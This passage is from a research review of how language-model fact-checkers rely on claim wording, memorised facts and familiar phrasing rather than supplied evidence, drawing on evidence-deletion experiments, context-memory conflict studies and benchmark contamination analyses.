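The models also accepted a conclusion more readily if its verb phrase was more common in general text than the premise's. This often works, because specific words such as "sprint" tend to be rarer than the general words they imply, such as "run". But when premises were random and names were masked, a more common verb phrase in the conclusion made wrong acceptances 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely.

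In a smaller test, GPT-4's F1 score was 15 points higher than the best possible random guesser's when memory pointed to the right answer, and 6 points higher when it pointed to the wrong one. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Two views of larger models

One view is that scale and reasoning have removed the old dependence on wording. A strong model, on this view, can compare two sentences well enough not to need a shortcut. The other view is that the dependence has moved to memory, to evidence that closely matches the claim, and to familiar phrasing. Larger models remember more facts, so they have more to fall back on. The two views make different predictions:

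| Test | If scale removed the dependence | If the dependence moved |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical evidence on unfamiliar facts | The verdict follows the evidence | The verdict often stays the same, since both versions match the claim equally well |
| Evidence against a remembered fact | Accuracy is as high as when the evidence agrees with memory | Accuracy falls, in large models too |
| Evidence removed | The verifier abstains, and larger models do so more reliably | The old verdict persists, mainly on well-known facts |
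| Claims newer than the training data | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls |

Qwen3's result on VitaminC supports the first view, at least for wording. But size may not be the main reason, since the same model lost most of its ability to catch altered numbers after fine-tuning on unaltered claims. Prompted models may avoid dataset shortcuts largely because nobody has trained them on the dataset.

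A model can also ignore the evidence by favouring one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most models favoured either "yes" or "no" on logic questions. As models got larger, this bias tended to shrink in Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, though not steadily in any of them, and tended to grow in DeepSeek-R1.

### Removing the evidence a verifier cites

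Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, developed a stricter version of the hidden-evidence test:

1. The verifier gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
2. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this for four rounds.

Once no evidence remains, the verifier should answer "not enough evidence". The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often verifiers gave the original correct verdict on FEVER claims.

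| Verifier | All evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one deletion overstate the problem. GPT-4o-mini cited only 70% of the gold evidence at first, which left much of it in place when the model judged the claim again. FEVER's annotators also didn't mark every sentence that could settle a claim. The figures after four deletions are a better guide, and they don't support the paper's conclusion that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence provided. Most of the prompted verifiers' correct verdicts disappeared when the evidence was removed.

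Memory is a likely cause of many of the correct verdicts that remained after evidence was deleted. After four deletions, GPT-4o-mini kept about 22% of its original accuracy on FEVER, which covers popular Wikipedia subjects, but less than 1% on SciFact, a set of specialised scientific claims. Popular pages may also repeat the same fact more often, so more evidence would remain after the deletions.

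Results from the two Qwen2.5 models give some support to the first view. After four deletions, the larger model kept fewer verdicts on all four datasets tested. But on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate change claims, it was also right less often with all the evidence present (52%, compared with 63% for the smaller model), so part of the difference is general caution. The result was similar in Pavlíček and colleagues' AVeriTeC test, where the larger Qwen model gave about half as many unwarranted verdicts as the smaller one.

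The fine-tuned Llama looks much worse than the prompted one, but its training included no claims labelled "not enough evidence", so it was unlikely to give that verdict. Without the cited evidence it scored 86%, not far above the 79% that RoBERTa reached from FEVER's claims alone, so the wording of the claims could explain much of its performance.

Training with deletions uses two versions of each claim's evidence, one complete and one without the sentences that settle the claim. The incomplete version is labelled "not enough evidence". This training nearly eliminated the persistent verdicts, including on three datasets the model had not trained on. It also made the model more reluctant to give a verdict in some cases. On Climate-FEVER, the model was right 75% of the time when given all the evidence, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning.

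### Evidence that contradicts memory

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models on passages that contradicted the models' beliefs. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model gave it consistently across several versions of the question and rejected the alternatives. Some passages were plausible and others were absurd, such as one that attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. The models answered multiple-choice questions instead of judging claims.

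When told to use only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. The gap can be written as

memory gap = accuracy when the passage agrees with memory − accuracy when it contradicts memory

GPT-5.2, the strongest model, had the largest gap, about 31 points for absurd passages. This suggests that scale has not removed the dependence on memory. But each model's questions were based on its own beliefs, so the models did not all answer the same questions.

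Passages also influenced GPT-5.2 when it was told to ignore them and answer from memory, so it did not simply prefer its memory. It was right 89% of the time when the passage agreed, 72% when the passage was absurd and only 34% when the passage was a plausible contradiction. It seems to have trouble ignoring whichever source the instructions rule out. The plausible passages gave answers that the original datasets accept as correct, so a model that followed them disobeyed the instruction but was not necessarily factually wrong.

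Earlier studies seem to disagree about how often models keep their remembered answers when a text contradicts them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the evidence the studies used. Models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in a passage, but followed the text 96% of the time when Xie and colleagues gave them a fluent passage written to contradict their memory. Tests that use crude edits may therefore overestimate how often a model would keep its remembered answer when given a convincing false article.

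There is little evidence that model size alone solves the problem. Triedman and Shmatikov cite ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset on which larger models were more susceptible to such conflicts than smaller ones in the same family. This fits the second view, but ConflictBank also found models highly receptive to outside evidence. A decisive test would give several sizes of one current model near-identical evidence about both famous and obscure facts. If memory is the cause, the errors should occur mainly on the famous facts.

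### Contamination and new claims

FEVER's evidence comes from Wikipedia, which is standard training data for language models. A model may therefore know the facts behind a claim, or even have seen the claim with its label. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions and found that one collection contained 28% of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 33% of ARC-Challenge, a science test. These figures don't cover FEVER, but its claims have been public since 2018.

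Suppose a model remembers the right verdict for a share *m* of the claims and judges the rest from the evidence with accuracy *r*. Its score is

score = m + (1 − m) × r

If it remembers 60% and judges the others with 75% accuracy, it scores 90%. On claims it couldn't have remembered, it would score 75%.

Strong models can judge many claims without evidence. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 out of 100 on AVeriTeC's real claims and 99.5 on simple statements about cities. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 was more cautious, answering "not enough evidence" on nearly half the claims when it had only its memory to go on.

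Bernardelle and colleagues compared accuracy with and without gold evidence for two sizes of model in each of two families:

| Model | Climate-FEVER, claim only | Climate-FEVER, with evidence | HoVer, claim only | HoVer, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 80% | 55% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 84% | 58% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 83% | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82% | 85% | 64% | 65% |

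Without evidence, the larger models scored higher than the smaller ones, and on Climate-FEVER they gained less from having it. Evidence added 8 points to the smaller Llama model's score and 1 point to the larger one's. The larger models may rely more on memory, but a model could also use the evidence every time and still get mostly the same claims right as it would without it. The published figures also imply that about 72% of Climate-FEVER claims share one verdict, so a model could score about 72% by always giving that verdict. On HoVer, the gains may be small because the models failed to combine the evidence rather than because they ignored it.

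Testing a model on claims newer than its training data should reduce the role of memory, but a recent date doesn't guarantee this. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks published after six models' training data ended. It compared model-generated articles to the published fact-checks and treated close similarity as a sign of contamination. Some claims still crossed the contamination threshold on all three similarity measures for all six models.

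Some of these claims concerned old events or established policies. Others were new, but a model could settle them by combining older facts. For example, checking a claim first made in late 2025 about the 1969 Moon landing would require only older facts. A proper test therefore needs claims that can only be checked with new facts, matched with older claims of similar difficulty. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the new claims were harder.

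### When using memory is a mistake

Whether a verifier should use its memory depends on the task. If it has to decide whether a text supports a claim, it should not use its memory, even when the text is wrong. The same applies when a model grades answers against a reference. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the reference answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. One response agreed, but it also recommended dangerous remedies taken from the supplied passage, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because of those remedies.

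If the task is to decide whether a claim is true, a verifier that ignored everything it knew would be easy to mislead with planted evidence. A human fact-checker would rightly doubt a single page saying that D'Antoni directed *Bullitt*. Suppose a verifier's memory gives that only a 5% chance of being true, and the page comes from a source that is right 90% of the time. Using the odds rule for weighing sources,

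odds after one report = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

This corresponds to a probability of about 32%, so the verifier should still rate the claim as probably false. A second, independent source of the same quality would raise the probability to 81%, and the verifier should then rate it as probably true.

A model should give its memory less weight when the fact could have changed. Schuster and colleagues (2019) give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until she won in July of that year. A model trained before then should accept a reliable report of her win, however strongly its training supports the old answer.

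A system could handle both questions by basing its verdict only on the evidence and separately flagging any conflict with the model's memory. Sun and colleagues tested something similar by giving models two conflicting passages, one of which agreed with their memory, and expecting them to report both answers. When both passages were plausible, OLMo2's F1 score rose from 43% at 7 billion parameters to 61% at 13 billion, but Qwen2.5's fell from 60% at 7 billion to 59% at 14 billion. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, did no better, scoring 60%.
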